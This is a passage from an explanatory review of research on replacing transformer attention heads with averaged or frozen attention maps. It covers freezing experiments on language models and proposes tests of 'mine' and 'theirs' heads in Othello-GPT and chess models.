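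| Is the sentiment positive? | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |
| Which words are names? | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
| What part of speech is each word? | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |

When the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the averaged maps kept only a quarter of what the heads contributed. Averaging lowered the score by 12%, but the model scored 0.66 even with no heads. For identifying names and parts of speech, the averaged maps kept nearly all of the heads' contribution.

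The details of each head's average also mattered. When Hassid and colleagues gave every head the same simple pattern, in which weights declined with distance, the score for names fell to 0.77. Averages taken from a different dataset worked about as well as those from the task's own texts.

Performance fell more on predicting hidden words, the task these models were originally trained on. The average log probability of the right word fell by 1 to 1.5. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between) rose to between 2.7 and 4.5 times its original value. Hassid and colleagues suggest that the models are so specialised in this task that they adapt poorly to any change. They cite ELECTRA, which was trained on a different task and whose average log probability fell by only 0.44. But ELECTRA was already much worse at predicting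 hidden words, so it had less room to decline. A test on Othello-GPT would also use the model's original training task, so the larger losses are probably the better guide.

### Freezing heads during training

In September 2026, Li, Tai and colleagues published the most detailed study of averaged attention so far, *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* Their aim was to make training cheaper, because a head with fixed weights needs no queries, keys or softmax. They trained a language model with 124 million parameters and 144 heads on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text. Halfway through, they did the following:

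1. They ran the model on 32 sequences of 4,096 tokens and ranked the heads by the variance of their maps.
2. They fitted the compact form, with its position and offset preferences, to the average maps of the lowest-variance heads.
3. They fixed those heads' attention at the fitted averages and continued training everything else, including the heads' value and output weights.

Over three training runs, freezing 25% of the heads raised the final perplexity by an average of 0.77%, from 23.86 to 24.05. Freezing 50% raised it by 2.49%. In a single run of a model with about a billion parameters, the increases were 0.51% and 2.03%.

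The drop in performance depended heavily on whether the model could adapt afterwards. The next table comes from one run of the smaller model with 25% of the heads frozen.

| Training completed before freezing | Increase in final perplexity |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.72% |
| 40% | 0.72% |
| 50% | 0.66% |
| 60% | 0.71% |
| 75% | 0.94% |
| 100% | 8.17% |

Halfway through training, freezing the quarter of the heads with the lowest variance raised perplexity by 5.09% immediately, but by only 0.67% after the remaining training. The immediate increase better measures how well the averages represent the trained heads. By this measure, even these heads aren't constant enough to replace without raising perplexity, although some of the increase may come from the compact form, which only approximates each average.

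### What the recovery shows

A small loss after further training is weak evidence that the average described the original head. Li, Tai and colleagues showed this with two comparisons. In one, they removed the same low-variance heads, and in the other, they froze randomly chosen heads at their averages, matching the number in each layer. In all cases, they intervened halfway through training and then trained the model to the end.

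| Change at the halfway point | 25% of heads | 50% of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze low-variance heads | 0.66% | 2.50% |
| Remove the same heads | 0.81% | 3.03% |
| Freeze random heads | 1.28% | 3.63% |

Choosing heads by variance roughly halved the performance drop at 25%, so low variance does identify heads that are easier to freeze. But removing those heads lowered performance by only 0.15 percentage points more than freezing them did, so the model could make up for most of what they had done.

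The choice of fixed pattern also made little difference. Li, Tai and colleagues compared five:

- **The average map.** This is the pattern behind the results above.
- **A sharper average.** They averaged the scores and then applied the softmax.
- **A Gaussian sample.** They drew each score at random from a normal distribution fitted to its variation between inputs.
- **A Dirichlet sample.** They drew each row of weights at random around its average.
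- **A random positional pattern.** They chose the position and offset preferences at random.

With 25% of the heads frozen, the average map raised the final perplexity by 0.66%, and none of the other maps raised it by more than 0.78%. If a random positional pattern does almost as well after further training, the average map's success can't show that the head was following that average. The differences were larger with half of the heads frozen, when the increases ranged from 2.65% to 3.25%.

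A memory test suggests that models with frozen heads can learn to work differently. Li, Tai and colleagues froze 25% of the heads in fully trained models, continued training, and then taught the models to recall which values went with which keys. After practising on eight pairs at a time, the models with frozen heads were right 54% of the time on 64 pairs, compared with 26% for normal models. Freezing heads in a model that had already learned the recall task gave no consistent advantage.

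### Which heads are easiest to freeze

Most of the low-variance heads were in the early layers, with 21 to 24 of the 36 in the first four layers, depending on the run. They spread their attention more widely than other heads in the same layers, putting 19% of it on the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 41% for the others. Only 0.02% went to the first token. As a group, they don't look like previous-token or first-token heads.

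Part of the reason is that small weights keep a diffuse head's variance low. If a head spreads its attention in row 4,096 evenly over a different random half of the tokens on each input, the variances in that row add up to about 0.0002. For a previous-token head whose main weight has a standard deviation of 0.05, the total is at least 0.0025. The average describes the previous-token head much better, but the ranking would freeze the diffuse head first. A sharp fixed-offset head that is not selected for freezing may therefore still be nearly constant.

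KL divergence avoids this bias, but choosing heads by it worked worse. With 25% of heads frozen, the final perplexity rose by 1.07%, compared with 0.67% for variance. The gap was larger when Li, Tai and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, an existing language model with 1,152 heads, without retraining it. The table gives the average change in accuracy over five tasks, in percentage points.

| Heads frozen | Chosen by variance | Chosen by KL divergence |
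|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.37 | −3.27 |
| 20% | −1.79 | −12.11 |
| 30% | −4.79 | −12.44 |

The 10% result is the study's best evidence that some heads in a trained model can work with their attention fixed at its average, since the model had no chance to adapt. The tasks only required it to choose between given answers, though, so small changes in its predictions may not have affected the scores.

The KL results also show that a close match between maps doesn't guarantee a small loss in accuracy. At 10%, the heads chosen by KL divergence had a median divergence of 0.30 nats from their averages, compared with 0.58 for those chosen by variance, but freezing the KL-chosen heads reduced accuracy almost nine times as much. This may be because the model relies heavily on small changes in some of them, but the study didn't identify what those heads do.

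Testing heads one at a time can understate the effect of replacing many together. In the 124-million-parameter model, replacing a single head from the low-variance end raised perplexity by about 0.058% on average. If these increases added up, replacing 36 heads would raise perplexity by about 2%, but Li, Tai and colleagues measured a 5.09% increase when they replaced 36 at once. Earlier replacements alter the inputs to heads in later layers, and other heads can no longer make up for what is lost.

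### Testing the game families

No chess or Othello version of this test seems to have been published by October 2026. The closest experiments ablate heads without separating the fixed part of their attention from the part that varies. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* ablated 128 heads in turn and measured the effect on the score of a chosen move. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) removed heads from a board-game model according to how confidently their attention indicated a causal structure in each game. The model predicted legal moves better when the low-confidence heads were removed first than when the high-confidence ones were. Both experiments help show which heads matter, but an important head can still have the same attention map in every game.

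Replacing attention with its average would probably fail for at least one chess head. Jenner and colleagues found that in 29.8% of their puzzles, the largest attention weight in one of Leela's heads ran from the square where the first move lands to the square where the third move lands. These squares change from puzzle to puzzle, so an average would spread the weight over many pairs of squares. Cruz also found that this head carries information between different moves depending on the type of puzzle.

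Othello-GPT is a better place to start because each move is one token, so positions line up in every game. To test a theirs head, a researcher could average its maps over several thousand games without a pass, then run the trained model on new games with each of these maps in turn:

| Replacement map | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The head's averaged map | Whether the model needs the attention to vary between games |
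| Equal weight on every even offset | Whether the label "theirs" is enough |
| The head's real map from another random game | Whether the average causes harm by blending patterns that never occur together |
| Equal weight on all moves so far | Whether the model needs the pattern at all |

The averaged map alone can't test the label, because it contains far more detail than the label does. For 59 moves the map has 1,770 weights, while "theirs" specifies only which offsets the head gives more weight to. In Hazineh and colleagues' model, "theirs" heads in later layers give more weight to recent moves, so one of them might work well with its averaged map but badly with equal weights on all even offsets. Its label would then also have to describe at least how quickly attention declines with distance.

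The researcher should replace heads one at a time, then all the heads in a family together, without retraining. Counting illegal moves would be a poor measure by itself. Li and colleagues reported a 0.01% error rate for Othello-GPT, which is only about six errors in 1,000 full games. The top move can also stay legal while the rest of the prediction gets worse. Since the model learned from random legal moves, an ideal prediction gives every legal move the same probability. Measuring the KL divergence from that ideal would detect much smaller changes.

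Games with a pass would show whether the model needs these heads to track the player or only the position in the sequence. If the averages from games without a pass worked just as well after a pass, the model would not need the heads to adjust to it. If the loss rose sharply only after a pass, the heads' adjustment would probably matter. The second-layer head described in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* would be a good one to test, because its scores depend on both position and colour features.

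The test should also include a head that is expected to fail, such as the one in the 6 × 6 Othello model that attends to a move to D5. That move comes at a different position in each game, which an averaged map can't account for, so the model's reading of D5 should get worse. If it didn't, other heads might be supplying the same information, and a pass by any single "mine" or "theirs" head would be weaker evidence.

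If all the "mine" and "theirs" heads were made to attend only as their labels describe at once, and the model still worked almost as well, those labels would fully describe where the heads need to attend in the games tested.

Davis and Sukthankar's averages for the chess model cover only openings, so a researcher would need to compute new averages from longer games, preferably with random legal moves and no promotions. The researcher should report results for start and end squares separately, because a Window Pane head could pass on only one of them.
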